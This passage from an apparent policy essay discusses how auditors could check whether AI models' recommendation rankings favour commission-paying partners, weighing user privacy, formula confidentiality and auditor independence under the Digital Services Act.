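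Those audits will put users' privacy at risk. Ranking logs may contain what people told an assistant about a divorce or an illness, and removing names doesn't make such a story anonymous. Auditors can avoid much of this risk by using test accounts, which contain no real person's information. When they need real conversations, for example to learn whether assistants show more loans to people in debt, they could run their analysis on the provider's computers and take away only totals for large groups. Keeping detailed logs also creates a new store of sensitive data, so the law should limit how long providers keep them and forbid their use for advertising.

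Providers can fairly object to publishing a ranking formula, since rivals could copy it and sellers could exploit it. That is a good reason for auditors to inspect the formula confidentially, but it doesn't entitle the provider to suppress their findings. The Digital Services Act also makes companies pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and recover the fee from the provider.

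Some checks would need very little confidential information. An auditor could have the provider rerun test requests like Owen's with every commission set to zero, and count how often the partner hotel still came first. The auditor wouldn't need a real traveller's chats or the ranking formula, but would have to verify that the provider had removed the commissions.
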